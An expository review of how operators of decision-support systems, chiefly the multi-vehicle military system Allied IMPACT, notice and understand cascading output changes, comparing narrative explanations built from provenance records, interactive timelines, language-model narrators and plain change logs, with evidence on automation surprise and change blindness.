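# How human operators interpret cascading changes in the output of automated decision-support systems

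## What makes a changed output hard to interpret

A decision-support system is software that takes in data about a situation and gives a person something to act on, such as a recommendation, a risk score, a plan or a list of options. Hospitals, airlines, power-grid control rooms and armed forces all use such systems. The operator is the person who supervises the system and acts on its output or overrules it. The output keeps changing with the data, and much of the operator's work is working out what has changed, why, and whether to do anything about it. The work is harder when a system has many linked components, because a change in one can pass to the next and alter an output far from where it began. This is called a cascading change or, in some of the literature, a "flow-on effect".

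One well-documented case is Allied IMPACT (AIM), a military command system that lets one operator supervise more than a dozen uncrewed vehicles. Researchers from five countries developed it under The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) describes an earlier prototype, called IMPACT, whose software allocated vehicles to jobs, planned their routes and recommended courses of action, while the operator gave high-level commands, or "plays". AIM is much more complex. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports 22 components from 14 organisations. At trials in Jervis Bay, Australia, in November 2018, a single operator used them to manage 17 vehicles, six real and 11 simulated.

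Each remotely controlled vehicle used to have a team of people running it. In *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative*, Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues (2018) point out that such a team follows the vehicle's situation directly and can readily deal with events as they unfold. One person supervising a dozen vehicles cannot do this. In a system like AIM, they write, a change in a single piece of information can alter the "fused picture" (the one display that the system assembles from many sensors and reports), the limits on what the vehicles may do, the tasks offered to the operator, and the expected results of those tasks. The operator then has trouble keeping track of the effects and working out what caused an unexpected one.

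Other papers from the AIM team repeat this statement of the problem and extend it. Steven Wark and colleagues, in a paper for the 2018 workshop *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (organised by Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018), argue that the system must supply context as well as an explanation. By context they mean the background knowledge of the situation that the operator needs to interpret the explanation correctly. They think this matters most when there are several changes or flow-on effects. Cunningham, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues (2019), in *Provenance narratives and visualisation to support understanding and trust*, add that the changes often arrive while the operator is busy with another task or system that requires a different way of thinking.

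Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues trace one cascade through AIM. An uncrewed aircraft shadowing a suspected hostile craft began to move out of radio range. A component that checks policies detected the coming breach and raised an alert. A second component, which monitors plans, responded by requesting a communications relay so that the aircraft could continue its task. A task manager then called up an automated play to set up the relay, and the system took another vehicle off a background job to provide it. An operator watching that other vehicle would have seen only the last step, in which it left its job for no visible reason.

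It is uncertain how often operators lose track of why an output changed. The AIM papers give the designers' judgement, not a measurement, and none of the objective measures that Pongracic and colleagues list for the 2018 trials recorded whether an operator could trace a changed output back to its cause. In six live trials, an experienced operator worked the controls while seven subject-matter experts watched and rated the system. In seven simulated trials, the experts worked the controls themselves. Pongracic and colleagues report average mission completeness above 92%, accuracy above 95% in answering a commander's queries, and awareness of the situation that the experts rated "high" overall. However, an operator can know roughly where 17 vehicles are without knowing why one of them has just turned round. AIM's explanation tools were also available, and Pongracic and colleagues describe no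 trial without them.

The number of machines per operator is unlikely to fall. Dstl (2026), the British government's defence laboratory, describes a trial in Texas in March 2026 in which one operator controlled sensors, uncrewed platforms, target-designation tools and ground-launched missiles at once. (The messaging standard behind that trial is also called AIM but is unrelated to Allied IMPACT.) In *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, the engineer Eric Stephenson says one operator commanding air, surface and underwater vehicles together extends the Navy's reach without requiring more people.

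### Kinds of change

An output can change because the data changed or because the system did. If the system is a rule *f* that turns data *x* into an output *f*(*x*), then new data *x*′ takes the output from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x*′). A model update replaces *f* with a different rule *g*, which can take the output from *f*(*x*) to *g*(*x*) even if nothing in the world has changed.

Whether the input or the model changed determines where the operator should look for the reason. After an input change, the reason is in the data, and the operator may find it by examining the situation carefully. If the model was updated, the reason is in the software and can't be found by studying the map, a difficulty called update opacity. Anyone who has kept the old data can check for an update by running them through the current system. If the output differs, the system has changed, though the data may also have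 changed. An operator is unlikely to have time for this mid-mission. The AIM team's worked cases are input changes, such as the aircraft nearing the edge of its radio range or an updated intelligence report that leads the system to suggest reassessing an air vehicle's task.

Input changes also differ in how many arrive together and how far their effects spread through the system. A single change with a direct effect is usually easy to interpret. When the fuel gauge drops and the fuel warning comes on, most people connect the two. With simultaneous changes, two or more inputs have changed by the time the operator next looks at the output. One of them may have caused the whole effect, or only the combination may have. A cascading change can start from a single input, as the radio relay did, and still confuse the operator because the steps in between took place in components that nobody was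 watching. In practice, these kinds of change mix. A weather forecast and an intelligence report can arrive in the same minute, each set off its own chain of adjustments, and both change the same list of tasks.

### Noticing a change and understanding it

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call an operator's grasp of events situation awareness. The most widely cited model, by Mica Endsley, has three levels. Perception, the lowest, is noticing the relevant things and their state. Comprehension is putting those things together and seeing what they imply for one's goals. Projection, the highest, is anticipating what will happen next. In another paper from the workshop that Madumal and colleagues organised, Mor Vered and colleagues turned these levels into a scale for what a system can show its operator. At the bottom of the scale, the operator sees only a decision.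 The next levels show the input as the system perceived it, then the inferences the system drew from that input (such as what the weather means for an aircraft's availability), and finally its predictions, with their uncertainty.

Critics argue that situation awareness can be circular, because investigators infer from an operator's bad response that the operator lost it, and then use the loss to explain the response. This objection is strong when the term is used to explain an accident, but much weaker when its levels are used only to separate what an operator has grasped from what the operator has missed. For changed outputs, the important gap is between the lower two levels, because an operator can see that a recommendation has changed without knowing what the change means.

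Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, treat helping users notice a change and helping them interpret it as separate jobs for a display. A display supports "event detection" if users can spot an anomaly in the pattern on the screen, even when they cannot yet tell what it is. It supports "sensemaking" if users can explain the situation well enough to act on it, which requires showing the data in the context of past values, expected values and the values of related things. Their example is a marathon runner in hospital whose resting heart rate can be below the alarm threshold, so the alarm keeps going off. The staff easily notice the alarm, but they need to know that a slow pulse is normal for this patient. This guidance is based on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comment from designers and human-factors practitioners,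 not on an experiment with operators.

Much of the context that an operator brings to a display is in a mental model, a working picture of how the system and the situation behave. The operator uses the expectations it provides to judge whether a change is unusual. Someone supervising a dozen vehicles needs several mental models, because an aircraft trailing a suspect and a ground vehicle guarding a fence have different limits and fail in different ways. Wark and colleagues note that the AIM operator may have to switch between such models to see why a change matters.

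An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something the operator's mental model did not lead them to expect. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a survey study of airline pilots, defines it as a difference between expected and actual system behaviour that the crew discovers only when they notice something strange, by which time it may already have had serious consequences. Pilots typically respond by asking, "What is it doing now?" The study describes a three-part pattern: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. AIM's radio relay could easily fit this pattern. Nobody ordered the second vehicle to move, an operator might well not know that a policy checker can trigger a re-tasking, and without an explanation the display would show little more than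 the vehicle's new course.

The survey collected 200 questionnaires, and the researchers regard the sample as representative of Dutch commercial pilots. They estimate that each pilot has about three surprises a year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. Among the 176 pilots who answered a question about how the surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves, while an alerting system accounted for 7% and a fellow pilot for 5%. The 89% probably overstates how often pilots notice surprises themselves, since the researchers asked about the last surprise each pilot could remember, and pilots cannot remember a surprise that went unnoticed.

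Pilots' understanding of the system seems less consistent. In 63% of the events, pilots named a system malfunction among the causes. The researchers take this as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system, because aviation systems rarely fail, though some of the pilots may have been right. Pilots can also be surprised by behavior they understand. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, after which the aircraft can head back to the approach's starting point. "It is clear why it happens," the pilot wrote, but it still comes as a surprise for a fraction of a second.

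The survey compared two explanations for surprises. The first is complacency, meaning that people trust the automation too much, stop checking, and need to be more vigilant. The second is that people work from a mental picture that no longer fits, and revise it once the mismatch grows large enough. In that case, they need to know more about how the automation behaves in the situation at hand. The answers fitted the second explanation better. For example, 59% of the pilots who described a surprise said that it had not changed their trust in the automation at all. Pilots may be slow to accuse themselves of complacency, so the survey does not settle the matter, but it gives some reason to think that explaining outputs better would help where telling operators to pay more attention would not. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* treats surprises as breakdowns of coordination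 between people and automation, and reports the same patterns outside aviation, among physicians who use computer systems in critical care.

### The fuel example

Suppose a system offers the operator a task for an uncrewed aircraft only if the aircraft's range is at least as long as the route. The route is 80 km and the range is 100 km, so the task is on the list. Then two updates arrive at once. A hazard report forces a detour that lengthens the route to 95 km, and a wind forecast cuts the range to 90 km, so the system withdraws the task.

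| Situation | Route | Range | Range to spare | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 80 km | 100 km | 20 km | offered |
| New report only | 95 km | 100 km | 5 km | offered |
| Wind forecast only | 80 km | 90 km | 10 km | offered |
| Report and forecast together | 95 km | 90 km | 5 km short | withdrawn |

Neither change alone would have removed the task. The aircraft had 20 km of spare range. The detour used 15 km and the wind 10 km, so the aircraft could absorb either one but not the combined 25 km. The operator can't single out one change as the cause of the withdrawal, because reversing either would bring the task back. An operator who has seen only the hazard report will naturally blame the detour, and may wrongly conclude that this aircraft cannot fly a 95 km route, although it can on a calm day.

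Noticing the change requires the operator to spot that an item has gone from a list. Understanding it requires both new figures and the rule that compares them. Anticipating what comes next requires knowing that the task will reappear if the wind eases enough for the range to recover to 95 km. An operator who knows this may decide to wait.

In full, the operator needs to know four things:

- What changed. The task has gone, the route is 15 km longer and the range is 10 km shorter.
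- Why. The detour and the wind together pushed the route past the range, and neither would have done so alone.
- What else is affected. The hazard report may concern only this route, but the same wind could shorten the range of every other aircraft in the area, and some of their tasks may now be close to the limit.
- Whether to act. The operator can wait, give the task to an aircraft with a longer range, or overrule the system in the belief that the forecast is too gloomy. If the forecast turns out to be right, the aircraft will come down 5 km short.

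Formal requirements for such systems cover part of this difficulty. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives an example requirement that decision aids "shall provide explanations and rationales, and consequences of potential actions", and the accompanying rationale adds that this should not significantly disrupt the operator's task. A system could meet that requirement by justifying its current recommendation well, without telling the operator that it recommended something else a minute earlier.

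Designers and researchers have four main views on how to fill the gap. Some favour narrative explanation, in which the system recounts a change as a chain of connected events and supplies the missing context. The AIM team built a narrative generator to do this. Others prefer a change log, a plain list of changes linked to the main display, and can point to experiments in which people missed changes on their screens. Those who favour attribution would calculate how much each cause contributed and give the operator the numbers. A fourth group would explain fewer changes and delay each explanation until the operator has time to take it in.

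## The case for explaining changes as a story

A correct explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know the background. Suppose an operator sees that a vehicle has stopped patrolling a fence and asks the system why. The system answers, correctly, that the vehicle has left to provide a communications relay. The operator, who has been thinking about the fence and doesn't like the gap in the patrol, orders the vehicle back. This cuts off communications with an aircraft that was trailing a suspected hostile craft. The operator needed to be told about the aircraft, because the gap in the patrol gave no sign of it.

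Steven Wark, Marcin Nowina-Krowicki, Crisrael Lucero and Douglas Lange, who worked on AIM's explanation tools, think a system should handle such cases by telling a story. In their paper for the workshop that Madumal and colleagues organised, they write that someone who supervises many vehicles may have to switch mental models to understand a change, and that the system should help with that switch before it explains the change. People do this for each other with stories. A storyteller first establishes the situation and who is involved, then goes through the events and their consequences, so that the listener knows enough to judge the surprising event when it comes up.

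Explaining changes as a story also helps because operators can't request background information they don't know is missing. In the fence case, the aircraft may have been on the map all along, but the operator had no reason to look at it. A story includes the background whether or not anyone asks for it. Stories suit cascades especially well because a cascade already consists of parts responding to one another. The radio relay case begins with an aircraft nearing the edge of its range, continues through responses by different components, and ends with an outcome. If a display shows only the outcome, the operator has to reconstruct the rest.

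In *Graphical Narrative Interfaces*, Nakano and Goodrich propose a similar design, story-based summaries of accumulated data, out of concern for the time people spend working with displays. They point out that most interfaces for human-robot teams display information as it comes in, and that the time people need to work with such a display scales badly as the information gets more complex or has to be combined for a decision.

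Wark and colleagues don't recommend stories for everything. How much detail an operator needs depends on experience and on what the system has already explained. Someone who has been watching the aircraft for twenty minutes doesn't need the background explained. Wark and colleagues write that the story should ideally shrink as the operator catches up, until only an ordinary display is left. On this view, a story mainly helps someone returning to a situation after attending to something else.

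The argument gives good reason to think operators need context, but much less reason to think narration is the best way to provide it. The operator at the fence lacked one fact about another vehicle, and a line on the map joining the relay to the aircraft might have supplied it faster than a story. Wark and colleagues rely here on the observation that people commonly use stories to explain complex situations to each other, but people also use maps, checklists and briefings. A human storyteller can also watch the listener's face and skip ahead, while software needs some other way to do this. Only experiments can settle whether the narrative form itself helps.

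### Recording what happened

To tell a story about a change, a system needs a record of what led to it. AIM keeps its record in PROV, a standard format that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published in April 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define provenance as a record of who and what had a part in making, shaping or delivering some data or an object. The format has three basic types:

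- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects. It can be physical, digital or conceptual. AIM's entities include reports, assessments and tasks.
- An **activity** is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, for example by using, changing or producing them. In AIM these are actions and events.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for what another agent does. AIM's agents are software components, vehicles and people.

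The words "fixed aspects" allow the format to represent change. Moreau and Missier give the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can count as two entities, and the drive is an activity that used the first and produced the second. Similarly, an updated intelligence report is a new entity, linked to the old report as a revision of it. A system that overwrote the old report would have nothing to compare the new one with.

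Seven core relations connect the three types. The examples below apply them to the radio relay.

| Relation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity began to use an entity | The policy check used the aircraft's position |
| Generation | An activity finished producing an entity | The policy check produced an alert |
| Communication | One activity used something that another produced | The request for a relay used the alert from the policy check |
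| Derivation | One entity came from another | The new task came from the request |
| Attribution | An agent was responsible for an entity | The policy checker issued the alert |
| Association | An agent was responsible for an activity | The task manager called the relay play |
| Delegation | One agent acted for another | The task manager acted for the operator |

Moreau and Missier treat use followed by production as necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the first thing must also have influenced the second. A painter may mix a colour while producing a painting but never put it on the canvas, in which case the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The standard leaves it to whoever makes the record to determine whether there was influence. This problem arises constantly in decision-support systems. A route planner may read a weather report and then issue a route that would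 have been the same in any weather. If the record shows a derivation there, the resulting story will wrongly give the weather as a reason for the route.

The relations are also all in the past tense. They describe what has happened, which Moreau and Missier contrast with what may or will happen. An operator who wants to know whether a withdrawn task is likely to come back needs a forecast, which a provenance record doesn't contain.

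In AIM, the components exchange messages through a central hub, and the recorder is another component connected to it. While the system is running, the recorder reads these messages and uses them to fill in templates, which are prepared patterns of PROV relations. Nobody has to rebuild the other components, which is a considerable advantage because so many organisations built the system and its components use quite different kinds of AI. However, the recorder can record only what the components send. If a planner compares six vehicles and rejects five without sending a message about it, the record contains the chosen vehicle but no reason for the choice.

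### Turning the record into a story

Wark and colleagues generate a story in two stages. In the first, the generator starts from a single agent or entity, such as the task that puzzled the operator, and follows its relations through the record. It finds the activity that produced the task, then the entities that activity used, then the activities that produced those, and so on. Because it applies the same procedure at each step, it doesn't need an advance description of how the components depend on each other. The same record can also show the effects of a changed input, so the system can answer both "why did this output change?" and "what did this new report affect?"

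To turn the resulting network of linked items into a story, the generator has to decide what role each item should play. It does this using Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), a theory from linguistics. The RST site's *Intro to RST* traces the theory to a team working on computer-based authoring at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In about 1983, Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen could find no theory of what makes a text coherent that was detailed enough to program from, so they developed one by studying carefully prepared texts.

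In RST, a text is coherent when every part has a clear reason to be there. Most parts get their role from a pairing, in which a satellite supports a more essential passage, the nucleus, in a particular way, as evidence supports a claim. A nucleus can have several satellites, and a satellite can have satellites of its own, so a whole text forms a tree with one central statement at its root. Linguists use RST to analyse existing texts, whereas AIM builds the tree first and then produces the text.

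AIM uses five types of satellite: preparation, background, elaboration, continuation and conclusion. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* has formal conditions for three of them:

- A **preparation** satellite comes before the nucleus and makes the reader more ready for it, more interested in it or better oriented. Titles often do this.
- A **background** satellite makes some element of the nucleus easier to comprehend. The condition is that the reader won't understand the nucleus well enough before reading it.
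- An **elaboration** satellite adds detail, for instance a step in a process, a part of a whole or an attribute of an object.

The standard list doesn't include continuation or conclusion, which, judging by their names, seem to mean the next event in a series and the final outcome. The argument for context depends mostly on the background relation, whose formal condition fits the operator at the fence almost exactly.

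The standard list also has four relations for causes and results, which separate deliberate actions from events that nobody chose. AIM's five include none of these, which is surprising in a tool for explaining causal chains. AIM can still state a cause in the wording of an individual element. If it doesn't, the operator will probably supply one, because readers routinely infer connections that a text leaves unstated. In an example on the RST site, a short text about Darwin never mentions evidence, yet the reader takes his contributions to geology as evidence that he worked as a geologist. An operator who hears that a forecast arrived and that a vehicle then turned round will likely conclude that the forecast caused the turn.

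The tree makes the story easy to shorten. The generator can cut a branch, such as a satellite and everything attached to it, and the remaining parts stay linked to the central statement. The shorter version still reads coherently, but it may omit something the operator needs.

In the second stage, the generator turns the tree into a presentation. It uses a model of the operator's likely information needs, previous interactions with AIM and current workload to decide how much of the tree to include and in what form. In AIM's first version, a table showed the timeline of activities while a virtual human, an animated figure on the screen, described the sequence aloud. A map highlighted the places and vehicles as the narrator mentioned them. The presentation also included captions and a summary page for the operator to review. Wark and colleagues add that a virtual human can convey urgency, risk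 or uncertainty through its manner, but this claim needs to be tested on listeners. Since the operator may be dealing with several events at once, the system notifies them that something has changed and that a story is available.

Putting events in a good order is a research problem. Dall and Donnelly (2017), in a technical report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, worked on an algorithm for sequencing events in automatically generated narratives. They used only one scenario, though a large one, and left open whether the algorithm would work on others or whether someone would have to tune its weights each time. Their measure of "temporal tension" caused problems because the tempo of events varies within and between scenarios. Cascades could make this worse. For example, an aircraft may drift towards the edge of its radio range over half an hour, after which four software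 components respond to each other within seconds.

The larger difficulty is where the context comes from. Wark and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no prior knowledge of the dependencies within AIM or of the environment where people use it. Yet Lange (2022), in *Autonomous decision provenance as a requirement for building trust*, describes the provenance model as spare, and uses the RST structures to add knowledge of the application and of how to present it. Both statements can be true. The messages show which component affected which, so nobody has to write that down beforehand. But they are unlikely to include the fact that losing contact with an aircraft near a hostile craft is serious, because everyone who designed the system already knew it. Someone has to add that knowledge to the templates. The record is therefore weakest on the background, which was the main reason for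 telling a story.

### The two cases from AIM

The first implementation dealt with a case in which an updated intelligence report reached the operator and AIM suggested reassessing an air vehicle's task. An operator watching the vehicle might think the task was going well and see no reason to reassess it. The generator starts from the reassessment and traces the activities and reports that led to it back to the update, collecting the agents responsible. A short version, told in chronological order, could read: "This vehicle's task relied on an intelligence report. A new version has arrived, with changes that may affect the task. The system suggests reassessing the task." The next level of detail would add who sent the update and which components processed it.

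Cunningham and colleagues build a tree from the same events but start from the operator instead of the task, which changes the emphasis. A story that starts from the task explains why this vehicle needs attention. One that starts from the operator covers what the operator received and what that led to, which might suit someone taking over a shift.

When someone asks AIM to explain the radio relay, the generator finds the relay in the record. It then follows the chain of events back through the plan monitor's request and the policy checker's alert to the aircraft that was shadowing a suspected hostile craft.

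The story then presents these steps in reverse. It starts with the aircraft and the craft it is following, which an operator worried about the fence had not thought to ask about, and ends with the missing patrol vehicle. This is probably the best illustration of what the approach can do. Most of the answer to a question about one vehicle lies in the situation of another, and the generator finds it by following links.

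It is less clear how far back an explanation should trace the causes. Somebody ordered the aircraft to shadow the craft, somebody else wrote the policy on radio range, and both presumably had reasons. A human explainer stops on reaching something the listener already knows. A generator can do the same only if it has a good model of the operator. Otherwise it has to stop at a fixed depth, which will be too shallow for some operators and tedious for others.

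Neither case shows how well the method works on a tangled cascade, where several chains cross and an operator probably needs the most help. Wark and colleagues write that the method can extend to arbitrarily complex situations in AIM. Cunningham and colleagues describe the intelligence report as a deliberately simple case, with enough interacting parts to show the value of a narrative but few enough to avoid problems of scale. The relay is a single chain with hardly any branches.

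### The fuel example as a story

In the fuel example, a hazard report and a wind forecast arrive together and the system withdraws an aircraft's task. The table shows the kind of story AIM's method is meant to produce, along with the source each part would need.

| Part | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | "There is a change to this aircraft's task." | The new task list |
| Background | "The system offers the task only if the aircraft's range is at least as long as the route. Until now the route was 80 km and the range 100 km." | The record for the figures, a designer for the rule |
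| Continuation | "A hazard report has forced a detour, so the route is now 95 km. At the same time, a wind forecast has cut the range to 90 km." | The record |
| Nucleus | "The aircraft would now come down 5 km short, so the system has withdrawn the task." | The record and the rule |
| Elaboration | "It could have coped with either change alone." | Two extra calculations with the rule |
| Conclusion | "The task will return if the range recovers to 95 km." | The rule, applied to a possible future |

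This explanation is better than a notice that the task is unavailable. It covers what changed and why, and the last line gives the operator a reason to consider waiting. The elaboration and the conclusion are arguably the two most useful sentences, but neither is in the provenance record. PROV can show that the planner used both the new route and the new range, but not that the task would have stayed available after either change alone, since nobody ran the planner on those cases. To produce these sentences, a generator that works only from the record would also need access to the rule or a way to rerun the planner with one input changed back.

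A story also has to put one of the two updates first, but they arrived at the same instant, so neither order is accurate. In the version above, the wind comes last, immediately before the withdrawal, and a listener could easily take it as the deciding change. With the order reversed, the detour would seem decisive instead. The words "at the same time" help, and the elaboration corrects the impression if the operator is still listening. A chart with two bars might show the situation more fairly.

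The example also shows how a story might be shortened for an operator who already knows part of it. An operator who has just read both updates needs only the nucleus. For someone who has watched the margin narrow, two figures on the normal display (route 95 km, range 90 km) would be enough. If the operator has seen the hazard report but not the forecast, the best short version leaves out the detour but still mentions the wind. The system can choose the right version only if it tracks what the operator has taken in, and a log of opened messages is poor evidence of that because people forget messages they have opened.

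### The interactive timeline

When the record is large, the generator has to cut a lot to keep the narrator's spoken account short, so the AIM team and colleagues at the University of South Australia tried a visual alternative. Cunningham and colleagues present it as a complement to the narrator and suggest that a future system might combine the two.

Their display is a horizontal timeline with a row for each agent or object. An icon marks when an agent enters the events, and boxes along the row briefly describe what happened, so the user can read across one row to follow the history of a single vehicle or component. The user first sees a collapsed version with the outcome and, down the left side, the high-level agents, including those that started the events. Clicking on an activity shows the next level of agents involved in it. The designers can set the order of the levels, for example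 people above systems and systems above messages. One click on a commander's action would then show the systems that carried it out, and a second click would show the messages between them. Hovering over an agent or object shows a card with its details.

To build the display, the software simplifies the PROV record into statements with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "policy checker – raised – alert". It does this in two passes. The first goes through the RST tree, scores each agent and entity by its depth and position, and marks the ones to show at the start. The scores can also serve as a filter. The second pass returns to the original record and attaches all the remaining details, so a user can still find what the opening view leaves out. In the spoken version, the operator has to look elsewhere for any detail the generator cuts.

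The display came partly from an Australian law-enforcement research programme, and Cunningham and colleagues write about analysts as much as operators. An analyst with time can expand one row after another, but someone supervising a dozen vehicles has to choose which box to click, and so needs some idea of where the answer is. In the relay case, the collapsed view would need to show the aircraft prominently, or the operator might expand the patrol vehicle's row and find only an instruction to leave. The scoring could make the aircraft prominent, but it ranks items by their place in the tree, which may not match the information a particular operator lacks. Cunningham and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open how well it will scale to large records.

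### Language models as narrators

AIM's generator fills in templates, so someone has to write one for each kind of event, and every operator gets the same wording. Large language models can write a new explanation for each reader and answer follow-up questions, which has revived interest in narrative explanation since the AIM trials.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, call the approach "Explanatory AI". They argue that most existing methods explain how an algorithm reached its output, while the people who use the output want to know why it makes sense in their work. Their example is software that recommends a change in medication and justifies it with scores for the patient's age, blood pressure and kidney function. A developer can use the scores to check the software, but a nurse needs the clinical reasoning. Their design principles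 include presenting explanations as coherent narratives with clear causal chains, answering follow-up questions, adapting to the user's expertise and language, and layering explanations so that details are available on request.

These principles draw on a review of theory, observation of and interviews with six nursing staff in German home care, and interviews with six AI experts. The nurses' comments give the AIM team some support. They wanted explanations that sound like advice from a colleague, and, consistent with adjusting a story to the operator's workload, they tolerated more detail in quiet evening shifts than in busy periods, when they wanted "the bottom line". But users also tended to skip long texts and read only the first sentence, so they would miss the change if that sentence only set the scene. RST mostly leaves the order of nucleus and satellite open, so a generator could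 put the withdrawn task before the background, but in AIM the five relations also determine the order.

Both approaches also depend on a correct estimate of what the user knows, and one of the experts doubted that an AI has one. Meske and colleagues also warn that an explanation simplified for novices may omit an important qualification, and that novices are the least able to notice. They illustrate the principles with mock-up screens, but they haven't built a working system or tested whether such explanations improve understanding or decisions. The nurses in their study also talked mainly about documentation, training and routine care. Explaining a recommendation that has just changed because of something elsewhere in the system is a different problem, though operators under pressure probably want a short answer there too.

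A language model can give a reason that sounds right but is false, a risk that templates largely avoid. Given the fuel example, it might write that the system withdrew the task because the area had become dangerous. This sounds reasonable after a hazard report, but the system only compared two distances and never assessed the danger. Meske and colleagues guard against this by separating plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to the user) from fidelity (whether it matches the basis it claims to have). Their scheme allows an explanation to leave out a minor factor, but never to give a reason that the underlying decision doesn't support. They also ask separately whether the explanation is factually true, whether it agrees with accepted professional knowledge, and whether it helps the user act responsibly. If the system can't verify an explanation, it should normally withhold it or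 mark it as unverified, and in high-risk settings a person should confirm it. This is sensible in a care home, but withholding an explanation may do little to help an operator who has a minute to decide.

Other recent proposals tie the language model to a record, much as AIM tied its templates to PROV. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025), the closest to AIM, describes a prototype chatbot that answers questions about the output of a machine-learning system. Each time the user asks a question, the software adds provenance to the model's instructions, including the data sources and the procedure that extracted the data. The model can then focus on the parts that matter to this user and combine them with its general knowledge. That knowledge could fill in background missing from a sparse provenance record, such as why losing contact with an aircraft is serious,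 so that nobody has to write it down in advance. However, combining the two makes it harder for the operator to tell which statements came from the record and which from the model.

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter division of labour. A separate reasoning engine determines the clinical content and records the facts and rules behind each conclusion, and the language model only puts the result into words. An AIM built this way would keep its present generator's control over content and gain more natural wording, but the designers would again have to supply the context themselves.

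Some evidence suggests that the structure of the record affects the quality of the text. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) tests explanations for optimisation software, which draws up schedules and plans under many constraints. The researchers gave a language model either a set of conflicting constraints or a graph showing how the reasons connect. With the graph, the explanations were 20% more complete, measured by the reasons they mentioned, and about as readable, though longer. In one example, the explanation based on the graph mentioned all eight reasons, while the other mentioned only three. This supports AIM's decision to organise the material before a person or program writes the story. The experiment measured what the text contained, not whether a reader would take in all eight reasons.

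A richer record could also cover changes in the system itself. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV to trace formal arguments, such as those required for certification, back to their evidence. The record includes which model version produced a draft and which person approved it. If a decision-support system recorded its model versions this way, a story could begin with the overnight software change, and the operator wouldn't waste time searching the map for a reason.

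*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) applies the idea to people who run automated infrastructure. A language model would help them reconstruct the reasoning behind a configuration change and check it against declared policy. Because the model's output may be wrong, separate deterministic checks would limit the harm it can do. These checks can block a bad command but are less useful against a wrong explanation, because an operator who believes a false account of one change may then make a valid but mistaken decision about the next.

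## The case for a plain log of changes

A log of changes lists what changed, when, and on which vehicle or task. It gives no reasons, so it can't give the operator a false one, and the operator works out the rest. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John argue that software should detect changes and list them. They point out that most situation displays show only the current state, so an operator can find a change only by remembering how things looked before, and that people overestimate how well they do this.

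AIM's narrator addresses a different problem. An operator must notice that a vehicle has left the fence before asking why it left. AIM does notify operators that a story is available, but these notices also depend on software to select which changes trigger one.

### Changes that people miss

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change, often a large one, when attention is briefly elsewhere. Normally a flicker or movement draws the eye to the change. A person who is blinking, looking away or closing a window at that moment misses this cue, and can then detect the change only by comparing what they see with what they remember.

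Change blindness can occur even when a display shows very few objects. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) had participants perform naval command tasks on a display with eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of trials, participants needed two or more attempts to identify the object that had changed. On 15% of trials, they chose wrongly three times and then did no better than guessing.

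In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) simplified a display that the US Army already used. The map never held more than two icons, one of which marked the user's own position and never changed. Eighteen students watched for changes and reported them, and had no other task. They caught every icon that appeared or disappeared, but missed about a quarter of the changes in vehicle type. They caught only 53% of changes between two similar-looking symbols. They also missed more than a quarter of short moves near the edge of the map, where an approaching enemy would probably first appear.

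The students also occasionally had to do a small job on the same system, such as sending a message. When an icon changed just as they were finishing one, they detected the change only about half the time. Students who had never used the system may do worse than soldiers, and the changes had no tactical meaning that might have made them stand out. But a real operator has to watch far more than one icon.

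After a longer interruption, everything on the map may have moved, as St. John and Smallman (2006) point out in *Getting Back Up to Speed*. Before looking for changes, the operator has to work out which current symbol is the one that used to be somewhere else, and with dozens of similar symbols this may be close to impossible. In the second of their experiments described below, people without any aid missed 30% of the significant changes that happened while they were watching the screen, and up to 48% of those that happened during an interruption. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* reports that an interruption such as answering the telephone significantly reduced controllers' situation awareness.

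The claim that people overrate themselves has somewhat weaker support. In Smallman and St. John's first experiment, unaided participants' confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task. Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, tested the same idea with a card trick in which the magician secretly swaps the cards. People who knew about the swap expected about 40% of viewers to notice a subtle version, and 22.5% did. They expected about 50% to notice an obvious version, in which all the black cards turned red, and 72.5% did. People can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how many viewers will notice a change. Overestimating is the dangerous mistake for a designer, who may decide that a change is obvious enough without help from the software.

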